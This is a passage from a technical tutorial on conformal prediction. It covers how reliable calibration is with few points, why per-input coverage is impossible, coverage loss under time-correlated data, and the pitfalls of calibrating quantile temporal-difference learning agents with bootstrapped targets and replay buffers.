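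| Calibration points | Rank of Q | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

Nine calibration points are therefore enough for the guarantee but too few for a dependable interval. With 1,000 points, about 96% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) uses this figure to justify 1,000 points as a rule of thumb, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends the same number.

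A user who wants more certainty about the coverage from one particular calibration set can choose a higher rank. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to find this rank from the binomial distribution. To be 95% sure that coverage is at least 90%, we need at least 29 calibration points, and with exactly 29 we must use the largest score. With 1,000 points we use roughly the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, so the increase in width is usually small.

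This stronger guarantee needs i.i.d. data, whereas the average guarantee needs only exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the empirical distribution of the calibration scores must approach the true distribution as n grows, which exchangeability alone does not ensure.

### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

CQR adds the same Q at every input, so it cannot fix intervals that are too narrow at some inputs and too wide at others. The uneven rule for the original cart, which covers 100% of totals on a full battery and 80% on a weak one, already has the right average coverage, so with a large calibration set, Q is close to zero and CQR barely changes the rule.

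A better score would help with this rule, but no score can give a useful guarantee at every input, by an impossibility theorem of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it by adding a rare event that is unlikely to appear in the data. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input. Let x be a camera image that has no chance of recurring exactly, and let y be an absurd total, such as a million points. Suppose also that a second warehouse is identical to the first except that, with probability one in a million, a shift starts with image x and ends with total y.

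In the second warehouse, y is the only total that ever follows x. For the guarantee to hold there, the method's interval at x must include y with probability at least 90%. But a log of 1,000 shifts has a 99.9% chance of containing no such event, and a log without one can't be distinguished from a log of the first warehouse. The interval at x in the first warehouse must therefore also include y, with probability at least 89.9%. Making the event rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as we like.

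The same argument works for every other value of y, so every total, however implausible, has at least a 90% chance of being in the interval at x. The interval's expected length is therefore infinite. A method that ignored the data and returned the whole number line 90% of the time, and the empty set otherwise, would do as well. The result applies even if the real warehouse is simple and predictable, because the guarantee must also hold for the imaginary one.

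Barber and colleagues asked whether a method can provide the weaker guarantee of 90% coverage within every group of inputs that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude solution is to use 99% intervals instead of 90% ones. These miss at most 1% of all outcomes, so even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 10%. Barber and colleagues prove that if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size or larger, no method can achieve a meaningfully shorter expected length.

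We can make the problem manageable by choosing groups in advance and calibrating each one separately, using only its own scores, as Vovk proposes. The cart's agent would compute one Q for full batteries and another for weak ones, and the rank argument would then guarantee 90% coverage at each battery level. Each group needs at least nine calibration shifts, and many more for stable coverage, so this works only for a small number of groups.

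*Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression* (Alaa, Hussain and Sontag, 2023) extends this to inputs with no obvious groups. The method divides the inputs into regions, calibrates within each one and reports the region along with the interval. A doctor can then check whether the patients in that region resemble the one being treated. The guarantee is still an average over the region, so coverage can differ between patients within it.

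Average coverage puts some limit on how low coverage at individual inputs can be. Colombo shows that, for any fraction δ, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs must have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With a 90% target (α = 0.1), at least half of the inputs have coverage of 80% or more, and at least four fifths have coverage of 50% or more. For nine tenths of the inputs, the bound falls to zero. This is unavoidable because intervals that always fail on a tenth of the inputs and never fail elsewhere also average 90%.

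The bound is tighter if coverage varies little between inputs. If V is the variance of coverage across inputs, coverage is at least 1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ) for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. For the uneven rule, V is 0.01, so at least four fifths of inputs have coverage of 70% or more, whereas the simpler bound guarantees only 50%. V is unknown in practice, and estimating it requires more data and an estimate of coverage near each input.

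### When a valid interval is useless

Poor quantiles make the corrected intervals wider but don't reduce average coverage. Suppose a network has learned nothing about the original cart's battery and outputs 35 for both quantiles on every shift. The score is then the distance between the total and 35. Full-battery totals from 40 to 60 and weak-battery totals from 10 to 30 both lie between 5 and 25 points from 35, so with a large calibration set Q is close to 23. The corrected interval runs from 12 to 58 on every shift, which is the same as the constant rule and is valid but far too wide.

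Even perfect quantiles can give intervals that are wider than necessary. *Super-Level-Set Regression* (Braun, Jordan and Bach, 2026) points out that CQR is designed to have the same miss rate at both ends, which is inefficient when outcomes are skewed. For example, if delivery delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles runs from 0.5 to 30 minutes, but the interval from 0 to 23 minutes also contains 90% of delays. The second interval is narrower because it includes the shortest delays, which are the most common, and leaves out more of the rare long ones.

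A single interval also fits poorly when outcomes form separate clusters. If the agent cannot see the battery level, its interval from 12 to 58 includes the totals between 30 and 40, which never occur. Two separate ranges could cover 90% of the totals with a combined length of 36 points instead of 46.

Braun and colleagues propose a method that learns such regions directly. It trains one model for the region's shape and another, with the pinball loss, for its size at each input. Training alternates between the two and reduces the region's volume near the desired coverage level. The resulting regions can be asymmetric or consist of several pieces. Braun and colleagues aim for the right coverage at each input but acknowledge that they can only approximate it, because the impossibility result also applies to their method.

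## How much coverage is lost when data are correlated over time?

The rank argument behind conformal calibration requires that every order of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Scores from successive hours in a warehouse don't meet this condition, yet conformal calibration often comes close to its target coverage on such data. To see why, suppose the agent's policy is frozen and the warehouse does not change. The process is then stationary, meaning that all stretches of hours of the same length have the same joint distribution, and only dependence between the hours can move average coverage away from the target.

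### Where the rank argument fails

Suppose the agent predicts its reward for each hour, and each hour's conformity score is the sum of two random shocks, one from that hour and one from the hour before. A blocked aisle, for example, may spoil the prediction in the hour when it appears and again in the next. If the shocks w₀ to w₃ are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, three successive scores are

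s₁ = w₀ + w₁, s₂ = w₁ + w₂, s₃ = w₂ + w₃.

The middle score, s₂, exceeds s₁ exactly when w₂ > w₀, and it exceeds s₃ exactly when w₁ > w₃. These events are independent and each has probability 1/2, so s₂ is the largest of the three scores 25% of the time. The process has the same distribution in reverse, so s₁ and s₃ are each the largest 37.5% of the time. If we calibrate on the first two scores and use the larger as Q, coverage in the third hour is therefore 62.5%. If the scores were exchangeable, each would be the largest with probability 1/3, and coverage would be 66.7%.

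A score in the middle of a sequence has similar scores on both sides and must exceed both to be the largest. The new score is always at the end, so it has a similar score on only one side. In this example, the new score is therefore more likely than a score in the middle to have an extreme rank.

Dependence also makes misses cluster, even if average coverage is exactly right. The warehouse is either quiet or busy, and each hour matches the previous one with probability 0.9. If the intervals miss 20% of outcomes in busy hours and none in quiet ones, they miss 10% on average. After a busy hour, the next is busy with probability 0.9, so coverage is 82%. After a quiet hour it is 98%. Marginal coverage averages over both histories, so it is still 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a temperature model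 calibrated during a long mild period and first used just after a heat spike. The calibration errors are small, but the next day is probably hot too, and the error will be large.

### How fast does dependence fade?

To bound the loss of coverage, we need to measure how quickly dependence on the past fades. The β-mixing coefficient β(g) measures the dependence between the history up to some hour and everything after a gap of g hours. It is the largest difference, over all events and all choices of that hour, between an event's probability under the joint distribution of the two stretches and its probability if the stretches were independent. If β(g) is zero, the stretches are independent.

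We can calculate β(g) for the quiet and busy hours. After m hours, the warehouse is in its original state with probability 1/2 + 0.8ᵐ/2, so knowing the original state changes the probability of each state by 0.8ᵐ/2. Skipping g hours means looking g + 1 hours ahead, which gives β(g) = 0.4 × 0.8^g. This is 0.4 for adjacent hours, 0.13 with a gap of 5 hours, 0.04 with 10 and 0.005 with 20.

A process is β-mixing if β(g) approaches zero as the gap g grows. The warehouse is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on the past only through the current state. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) states that β(g) falls exponentially for stationary Markov chains that approach their long-run distribution exponentially fast, and for the standard ARMA and GARCH models of time series. A Markov chain with finitely many states approaches its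 long-run distribution this fast if it can get from every state to every other and does not move in a fixed cycle.

### From a square root to a ratio

Oliveira and colleagues proved that split conformal prediction approximately keeps its coverage on stationary β-mixing data, whatever the model. Their proof cuts the calibration data into blocks. Blocks far enough apart are nearly independent, so the share of calibration scores below a given cut-off is probably close to the true share. Barber and Pananjady (2025) summarise the result in *Predictive inference for time series*. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss of coverage is at most of order √(g/n) + 2β(g), where the gap g is chosen to make this sum smallest.

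The square root is pessimistic because it reflects how far Q may be from its ideal value in one calibration set. Marginal coverage is an average over calibration sets, so overshoots and undershoots largely cancel. With 1,000 i.i.d. scores, for example, coverage varies by about 1 percentage point between calibration sets, but its average is within 0.1 points of the target.

Barber and Pananjady found a proof that avoids the square root. It uses a new quantity, the switch coefficient, which measures how much the distribution changes when we cut a sequence in two and swap the pieces. Take eight scores and a gap of two, and compare these lists:

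- s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₇, s₈
- s₅, s₆, s₇, s₈, s₁, s₂

Both lists consist of a run of four successive scores and then a run of two, with a gap of two between the runs. One list ends with the newest score and the other with an old one. The switch coefficient is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two lists. In a stationary process, each run has the same distribution in both lists, so only the dependence between the runs can differ. Each list is within β(g) of a list whose runs are independent, so the switch coefficient is at most 2β(g).

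For a score function fixed in advance, the proof then goes as follows.

1. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new score is at most the (1 − α)-quantile of all n + 1 scores. This is the counting step from the exchangeable case, and it holds for any data.
2. Delete g scores, keeping the new score at the end of the list. A quantile of a long list barely moves when we delete a few entries.
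3. Replace this list with the switched one, which ends with an old score. The probability that the last score is at most the quantile changes by no more than the switch coefficient.
4. Put the deleted scores back. Together, deleting and restoring scores lowers the quantile level by at most g/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration scores and a gap of 50, the cut-off falls at worst from the 901st smallest score to the 851st.
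5. Repeat this for every position in the sequence and average. In any list, at least a share p of the entries are at or below the list's own p-quantile, however strongly they depend on each other.

For a stationary process, the result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over g of [g/(n + 1) + 2β(g)].

A longer gap raises the first term and lowers the second. The table shows the best compromise for a 90% target when β(g) = 0.9^g. The last column gives the minimum of √(g/n) + 2β(g), without constants or logarithmic factors, so it shows only the approximate size of the earlier bound.

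| Calibration scores | Best gap | Bound on the loss | Guaranteed coverage | Bound with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 0.38 | 52% | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 0.060 | 84% | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 73 | 0.008 | 89.2% | 0.08 |

The gap appears only in the proof, so we don't have to choose it or know β(g) to run the method. But without an estimate of β(g), we can't say how much coverage the bound guarantees.

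The bound depends on how long the record is compared with how long the dependence lasts. If we recorded the same process 100 times as often, β would shrink more slowly, by a factor of about 0.999 per step. A million steps would then give roughly the same bound as 10,000 did before, and with 10,000 steps the bound would allow a coverage loss of 40 points. A cart that records data every tenth of a second takes about 17 minutes to record 10,000 steps.

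Coverage is lost through dependence between scores, which can be much weaker than the dependence between data points. A cart's position changes slowly, but if the model accounts for position well, its errors may be almost unrelated from one step to the next. However, if the model uses the last L observations as inputs, neighbouring scores share inputs and can be dependent even when the data are i.i.d. For this case, Barber and Pananjady replace g/(n + 1) with (g + L)/(n − L + 1). With L = 10 and 1,000 data points, the bound in the table rises from 0.060 to about 0.071.

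### How close is the bound to the real loss?

Barber and Pananjady simulated a process like the three-hour example, in which each error is the sum of the latest t + 1 random shocks. They used the true function as the model, set a target of 90%, and averaged each result over a million trials. Coverage was on target when t = 0, which makes the errors independent. For larger t it was below target, and the loss looked proportional to t/n. The theory gives the same rate, because errors with a gap of t between them share no shocks, so β(t) is zero and the loss is at most t/(n + 1). The bound can be far larger than the actual loss. In the three-hour example, where t = 1 and n = 2, the bound is 33 percentage points and the actual loss is about 4.

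Without further assumptions, however, the bound can be improved by at most a constant factor. Barber and Pananjady prove this with a process that, with probability b/4, produces scores that rise at every step and otherwise produces i.i.d. scores. In the rising case the new score is almost always the largest, so the interval misses. The bound allows a loss of at most b for this process, and the actual loss is b(1 − α)/4. With b = 0.2 and a 90% target, coverage is 85.5%, whereas a loss of b would give 70%. The dependence in this example never fades, because we can tell from a few scores which case we are in, however long the gap. The example shows that the β term is necessary, but it is a poor model of a warehouse where a busy hour has almost no influence a day later.

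Dependence can also raise coverage. Suppose each score in the three-hour example is the current shock minus the previous one, because parcels that are late in one hour arrive in the next. With normally distributed shocks, the last score is the largest 31.7% of the time, so coverage is 68.3% instead of 66.7%. Barber and Pananjady prove that, if no scores are tied, coverage can exceed the target by at most the same dependence terms plus a small rounding term.

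In some processes the influence of the past fades even though β(g) does not. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, use the example Yₜ = (Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ)/2, where the shock εₜ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In binary notation, each step shifts the digits one place to the right and inserts the new shock at the front. Every value therefore contains the complete history, although the effect of an old shock halves at every step. Zhai and colleagues measure how much later scores change when a single past shock is replaced, instead of using β(g). Their bound covers this process but is much weaker. With their estimates of the dependence, it still allows a coverage loss of about 5 points with a million calibration scores.

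### When the model has seen neighbouring data

The bound in the table assumes that the calibration data were not used to choose the score function and are independent of the training data, as when the model was trained on data from another warehouse. But usually we train on the earlier part of the same record and calibrate on the hours immediately after it. If the model has fit the effects of a blocked aisle in the last training hour, it may predict the next few hours unusually well. The scores for those hours are then too small to represent hours much later.

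Barber and Pananjady deal with this by setting aside the first h calibration scores in the proof. The loss is then at most the minimum, over both g and h, of

(g + αh)/(n − h + 1) + 2β(g) + 2β(h).

With β(g) = 0.9^g and 1,000 calibration scores, this raises the bound from 0.060 to 0.073, with h at about 67. Leaving a real gap of 67 hours between the training and calibration data removes the αh term. If 1,000 calibration scores remain after the gap, the same argument gives a bound of about 0.062. A random split, as in the original CQR procedure, would instead put training hours on both sides of almost every calibration hour.

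Leave-one-out methods have this problem. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) simulates a process in which each value is the sum of the current and previous shocks, and the task is to predict the next value from the current one. The model finds the two training values most similar to the current one and averages the values that followed them. With 200 data points and a 90% target, split conformal coverage stayed close to 90%, but leave-one-out coverage was far lower and fell further as the number of dimensions grew.

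In high dimensions, the values most similar to a given one are usually its neighbours in time. A left-out point has a neighbour on each side, and each neighbour's outcome shares a shock with the outcome we want to predict. The newest point has no later neighbour, and its expected squared error is about twice that of a left-out point. Jiang and colleagues therefore leave out a window of later points along with each point. This brought coverage close to that of split conformal prediction and gave consistently smaller prediction regions, because the final model trains on all the data. The method requires one refit per data point, a window at least as long as the dependence, and a model that changes little when we remove a few points.

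### Using fewer calibration scores

If neighbouring scores are correlated, we could calibrate on only every K-th score. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) analyses this method for Markov chains, including ones that have not yet reached their long-run distribution. Its bounds depend on the mixing time t_mix, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within 0.25 of the long-run one from any starting state. In the example of quiet and busy hours, t_mix is four hours.

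With all n scores, their bound on the loss is of order √(t_mix ln n / n). With thinning, it falls to t_mix/(n ln n) at the best K, which is of order t_mix ln n. These are upper bounds, so the gap between them may not reflect the actual difference in loss. Barber and Pananjady later lowered the bound for the full set to order t_mix ln n / n when β(g) falls exponentially, as it does for these chains in their long-run state. The thinned bound is still smaller by a factor of about (ln n)², but the thinned intervals may cover too much by about t_mix ln n / n.

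Thinning a small sample also leaves few scores for calibration. If β(g) = 0.9^g and n = 1,000, Zheng and Proutiere's formula gives a K of about 70, which leaves 14 scores. For a 90% target, we must then use the largest score. If the 14 scores were independent, average coverage would be 93.3%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between calibration sets.

In their simulations, coverage with thinning was above the target when few scores remained, and all methods approached the target as n grew. On minute-by-minute exchange rates (43,200 calibration points) and hourly electricity prices (12,960 points), coverage was close to the target with or without thinning. Thinning therefore seems most useful to someone who must avoid undercoverage and has a long enough record to discard most of it.

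### Judging coverage over one stretch of time

Even with the right marginal coverage, the share of the next 100 hours' outcomes that fall inside their intervals will vary by chance. Correlation makes it vary more, because misses cluster. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for large calibration and test sets with sufficiently short-lived dependence, this share is approximately normal around 1 − α. Its standard error is σ√(1/n + 1/m), where n is the number of calibration scores, m is the number of test hours, and σ² is the variance of a single hit or miss plus its covariances with all earlier and later ones.

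In the example where misses occur only in busy hours, the variance is 0.09 and the covariances add 0.08. With 1,000 calibration hours and 100 test hours, the standard error is 4.3 points, compared with 3.1 if the hours were independent. Coverage would be 82% or less about 3% of the time, compared with 0.6% under independence. Someone who ignored the correlation might conclude from coverage that low that the calibration had failed. In practice σ is unknown, but we can estimate it from how much coverage varies between blocks of calibration data.

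This formula fails when the hits and misses have long memory, meaning that their correlations fade so slowly that the sum is infinite. For example, if the correlation between prediction errors h steps apart falls like h^(−0.2), ten times as much data reduces the typical deviation only by a factor of 1.6, instead of the usual 3.2. The deviation also no longer follows a normal distribution. Zhai and colleagues estimate its distribution by repeating calibration and then testing on shorter blocks of past data.

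### Methods made for time series

Other methods change the calibration itself. In 2018, Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed block permutation, which treats blocks of consecutive data, instead of single points, as approximately exchangeable. For each candidate value of the next outcome, the method rearranges the blocks and computes the score that lands in the final position. It keeps the candidate if more than a share α of the arrangements give a score at least as large as the candidate's own. The original version refits the model for every candidate, while a faster one trains the model once on separate data. Oliveira and colleagues point out that the theory for dependent data requires training to converge to an ideal score function, whereas the bounds for split conformal prediction hold for any model.

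EnbPI, which Xu and Xie introduced in 2021, avoids splitting the data. It trains an ensemble of models on random resamples of the data and computes each point's error using only the models that were not trained on that point. The interval comes from the quantiles of these errors, and new errors replace the oldest ones as outcomes arrive. Its guarantee also assumes that the model converges to the truth. Xu and Xie (2023) note in *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* that EnbPI can also fail because it uses the overall distribution of past errors even when the latest errors help to predict the next one.

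Their newer method, SPCI, trains a second model to predict the quantiles of the next error from the most recent errors, and refits it at every step. In the warehouse, this could widen the interval after a busy hour and narrow it after a quiet one, which would correct the uneven coverage of 82% and 98%. SPCI also divides the permitted misses between the two ends of the interval to make it as short as possible. The table shows results on three real series with a 90% target.

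| Data | SPCI coverage | SPCI width | EnbPI coverage | EnbPI width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 95% | 2.65 | 93% | 6.38 |
| Electricity | 93% | 0.22 | 91% | 0.32 |
| Solar radiation | 91% | 47.6 | 88% | 49.0 |

SPCI's intervals were much narrower on the wind data and slightly narrower on the solar data. But SPCI again depends on learned quantiles, without a held-out correction. For dependent data, Xu and Xie prove only that coverage at each input approaches the target as the record grows, provided the dependence between errors fades and the quantile model meets some regularity conditions. With a limited record, the second model can overfit like any other quantile regression. SPCI also needs each outcome before it makes the next prediction, which is impossible if the outcome is a return that the agent learns only at the end of a shift.

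The rank argument applies exactly if we have many independent series, such as records from separate warehouses that work in the same way. We can compute one score per series, for example its largest error, and compare it with the score of a new series. The coverage guarantee then holds even if the data within each series are correlated. But each series gives only one calibration point, so a 90% target needs at least nine series. We can use whole episodes of a learning agent as the series if its policy is fixed.

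### When is plain split conformal prediction enough?

Stocker and colleagues compared several methods on simulated series with 300 points each for training, calibration and testing. In one stationary series, each value was 0.8 times the previous one plus noise. A second had a slightly more complex dependence on past values, and in a third the spread depended on the last value. Over 50 repetitions, plain split conformal prediction came very close to its 90% target on all three, with narrower intervals than EnbPI. The less computationally demanding version of block permutation fell short of the target on all three, though its blocks were only two or three points long.

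Plain split conformal prediction is therefore a reasonable default for a stationary process if average coverage is enough and the calibration record is much longer than the time over which the data are correlated. Leaving a gap between the training and calibration data is an easy precaution. If a run of misses would be harmful, a method like SPCI may be worth using despite its weaker guarantee.

Coverage can also fall because the process itself changes. When Stocker and colleagues raised the mean by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period, coverage fell to about 84%. A longer calibration record from before the change would not have helped, because its scores would still have come from the old process.

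## What does reinforcement learning break, and does experience replay repair it?

A reinforcement learning agent changes the process that generates its data whenever it updates its policy. It also usually learns its quantiles from targets that contain its own earlier estimates rather than from complete returns, and this affects what a calibration set can measure.

### How an agent learns the quantiles of its return

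At the end of each shift, the cart's agent could compute the return from every state it passed through and reduce the pinball loss on those returns. Quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD) instead builds a bootstrapped target after each transition, equal to the observed reward plus γ times the model's own estimate of the return from the next state. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QTD and QR-DQN, a version for neural networks.

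For each state x, the model keeps m estimates θ₁(x), …, θₘ(x) at the levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m). Four estimates, for example, have the levels 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. A transition from x to x′ with reward r gives m targets, r + γθⱼ(x′), and each estimate then changes by

step size × (τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ(x)).

The expected pinball loss has slope F − τ at a guess, so this update is a small step down that slope, with targets in place of observed returns.

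Suppose the four estimates at the next state are 8, 12, 16 and 24 points, the reward is 2 and γ = 0.9. The targets are 9.2, 12.8, 16.4 and 23.6. With a step size of 0.8, the estimates at the current state change as follows.

| Level | Current estimate | Targets below it | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10 | 1 of 4 | −0.1 | 9.9 |
| 37.5% | 17 | 3 of 4 | −0.3 | 16.7 |
| 62.5% | 18 | 3 of 4 | −0.1 | 17.9 |
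| 87.5% | 22 | 3 of 4 | +0.1 | 22.1 |

The change in an estimate depends only on the number of targets below it. If the highest target were 236 instead of 23.6, the last estimate would still rise by 0.1.

QR-DQN replaces the table of estimates with a network that outputs a set of quantiles for each action. It selects the action whose quantiles have the highest mean, and builds its targets from that action's quantiles at the next state. It draws training batches from a replay buffer and computes the targets with a target network, an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles per action, so a 90% interval would run from about the 10th to the 191st.

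On 57 Atari games, QR-DQN's median score was 211% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, an earlier agent that learns only expected returns. These scores measure how well the agent plays, not the coverage of its learned quantiles. The best-scoring version used a smoothed loss that squares errors smaller than one point, and the minimiser of this loss is generally not an exact quantile.

### What the estimates converge to

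Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that QTD converges with probability 1 if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Their proof uses an idealised procedure that repeats two operations. The first replaces the return distribution at each state with the distribution of its targets, which multiplies the largest gap between any two candidate sets of quantiles by at most γ. The second keeps only m quantiles of the result, which cannot widen the gap. Repeating both therefore leads to a fixed point, a set of quantiles that the procedure leaves unchanged. QTD takes small, noisy steps in the same direction as this procedure and converges to such a fixed point.

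The proof assumes a fixed policy, a separate table entry for each state and, in its main version, a new independent transition from every state in each round. When rewards take only a few distinct values, a quantile may not be unique. The estimates can then converge to a set of points and keep moving within it. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) describes this as a difference from classical temporal-difference learning.

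The fixed point is generally not the true return distribution, because each round keeps only m quantiles and the next round builds on them. Rowland and colleagues give an example with two states, with rewards of 2 in the first and −1 in the second, and γ = 0.9. With m = 2, the learned distribution for the first state puts half its probability on a return of 20. The agent could earn 20 only by staying in the first state forever, which has probability zero. The error persists because the upper estimate is its own target, since 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. With 100 quantiles, one estimate is still 20, but the others fit the true distribution closely.

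Using more quantiles generally reduces the error. Rowland and colleagues prove that, with m quantiles and discount factor γ, the average distance between learned and true quantiles is at most 1/(2m(1 − γ)) of the range of possible returns. With 200 quantiles, this bound is 2.5% of the range for γ = 0.9 and 25% for γ = 0.99. If nothing random happens after the first ten steps, the bound for γ = 0.99 falls to 2.4%.

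Even a small distance does not ensure good coverage. If all returns from a state lie within 0.1 points of each other, an interval that is off by 0.2 points can miss all of them.

These results describe where the estimates end up after unlimited training. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with well-chosen step sizes, the distance to the fixed point after T rounds is of order √(m/T) for m quantiles, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of quantiles therefore requires about twice as many rounds to reach the same sampling error. This distance does not include the gap between the fixed point and the true distribution. The analysis assumes a simulator that supplies an independent transition from every state in every round. Neither proof covers a network whose policy changes during training.

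### Which assumptions fail?

Conformal calibration remains valid with inaccurate quantiles if the scores are exchangeable and computed from true returns. Errors in the quantiles then usually just make the intervals wider. In reinforcement learning, the agent lacks such scores for several separate reasons.

Successive transitions are correlated. Bounds based on mixing limit the resulting loss of coverage if the process is stationary or, like the Markov chains Zheng and Proutiere study, quickly approaches a long-run distribution. The returns within an episode often meet neither condition, even with a frozen policy. Suppose a shift has 100 steps, the agent knows the expected return at every step, and each reward adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The undiscounted return then has a standard deviation of 10 from the first step and 1 from the last. To cover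 90% of returns over all steps, a constant margin has to be about 11.9 points on either side of the expected return. At the first step, where the agent has to make its prediction for the shift, this margin covers only 76% of returns.

A new policy can change how often the agent visits each state, and therefore the average coverage. It can also change the return from a given state, because the return depends on all later actions. If better driving raised full-battery totals from 40–60 to 50–70, the old interval of 41 to 59 would cover 45% of the new totals. Correcting the mix of states would not help with this second effect.

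The agent must also wait to observe its returns. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100, and rewards after the first 100 steps can still contribute up to 37 of it. The agent must wait 459 steps to be certain that the remaining rewards will contribute less than 1. By then it may have changed its policy many times. Calibrating only on finished episodes can introduce another bias, since short episodes finish first.

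A bootstrapped target is available immediately, but the target for a stored transition changes whenever the estimate at its next state changes. An old conformity score may therefore measure the distance to a target that the agent no longer uses. A target network keeps targets fixed between its updates, which makes training steadier but does not bring the targets closer to the returns.

### Covering the target instead of the return

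In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, with γ = 0.9, the true return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the model's current estimate is 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A calibration set of a million such targets would show 100% coverage for the interval from 5 to 6, even though that interval never contains the true return.

Here the distance from the estimate to the target is (1 − γ) times the distance from the estimate to the return. An estimate that is 5 points from the return is 0.5 points from the target when γ = 0.9 and 0.05 points from it when γ = 0.99.

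Training eventually removes the error in this example. Suppose each update moves the estimate all the way to the target, and the agent always outputs an interval from the estimate to one point above it. This interval contains the target from the start but contains the return only after 16 updates. With γ = 0.99, the true return is 100, and an agent that starts from an estimate of 50 needs 390 updates. Target coverage is 100% throughout, so it can't be used to tell when the intervals start to contain the return.

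Training longer does not always help, because the fixed point can be wrong. At a fixed point of QTD, each estimate is by definition a τ-quantile of its own targets, so if rewards have a continuous distribution, the targets fall below it with probability τ. A conformal correction computed from enough independent targets would then be close to zero, however far the estimates are from the quantiles of the return. This limits what an agent can gain from calibrating its quantiles against bootstrapped targets, the method that *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo et al., 2024) proposes for its agent CEQR-DQN.

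### Does random replay make the samples independent?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes random draws from a replay buffer as "approximately i.i.d." *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to justify random subsampling for calibration. Lim and Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay*, disagree because the samples in a batch come from a moving window of a single trajectory and remain highly correlated.

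Random draws with replacement from a replay buffer are i.i.d. if we treat the buffer's contents as fixed. If we allow for the contents having turned out differently, the draws are generally not independent, because they all share whatever is unusual about that buffer.

Di Castro Shashua, Mannor and Di Castro (2022), in *Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers*, calculated how much correlation remains. Let C(h) be the covariance between two observations h steps apart in a stationary process. If we draw two random batches from a buffer of size N, ℓ steps apart, the covariance between their averages is

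(1/N²) · Σ (N − |d|) · C(d + ℓ), summed over d from −(N − 1) to N − 1.

In the earlier example, with quiet and busy hours coded as −1 and +1, successive hours have a covariance of 0.8. With a buffer of 1,000 hours, the covariance between successive batches is only about 0.009, so replay greatly reduces the correlation between training samples.

Di Castro Shashua and colleagues note that the covariance does not depend on the batch size. The correlation between batch averages rises with batch size, because averaging more draws reduces the variation specific to each draw but not the variation all draws share. In this example, the correlation is about 0.01 for single draws and 0.23 for batches of 32. If each batch contained the whole buffer, two batches drawn at the same moment would be identical.

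The remaining 0.009 is also the variance of the buffer's own average, and an average over about 110 independent hours would have the same variance. A million draws from the buffer would give us its average almost exactly, but they would estimate the warehouse's average no more precisely than those 110 hours would.

Shuffling the calibration set doesn't change the conformal correction Q, because Q depends only on the sorted scores. Drawing a random subset changes Q, but mainly by adding noise. Thinning the data can reduce the effect of correlation, but it doesn't update old scores to match a new policy.

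If we remove a randomly chosen transition from the replay buffer and calibrate on the rest, the random choice makes its score exchangeable with the others, so the interval covers it with the target probability. But the agent needs an interval for its next transition, which is not a random draw from the buffer.

Suppose half of the buffer comes from an old policy with scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half from the current policy with scores spread evenly between 0 and 20. For a 90% target and a large buffer, Q is 16, which covers 90% of random draws from the buffer but only 80% of new transitions under the current policy. A test on random held-out samples from the buffer would not reveal this gap.

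The network has usually trained on the buffer as well. If the agent draws a batch of 32 after every step, it uses each transition 32 times on average before the transition leaves the buffer. Scores from these transitions are training errors, which tend to be smaller than errors on new data. To keep both the calibration transitions and their neighbours out of training, the agent would have to reserve entire episodes for calibration from the start.

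### How many scores does a buffer contain?

An extreme case shows what goes wrong if we count transitions from one episode as separate evidence. Suppose we want 95% coverage, and the buffer holds 10 independent episodes of 100 steps each, collected under a fixed policy. Suppose also that all steps in an episode have the same score, which could happen if one hidden fault, such as a worn wheel, determined how wrong the predictions were throughout the episode.

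If we count 1,000 scores, Q has rank 951, which is 1,001 × 0.95 rounded up. The episode with the largest score fills ranks 901 to 1,000, so Q is the largest of the 10 episode scores. If no episodes tie, a new episode's score is equally likely to take any of the 11 ranks. It therefore exceeds Q with probability 1/11, and coverage is 10/11, or about 91%.

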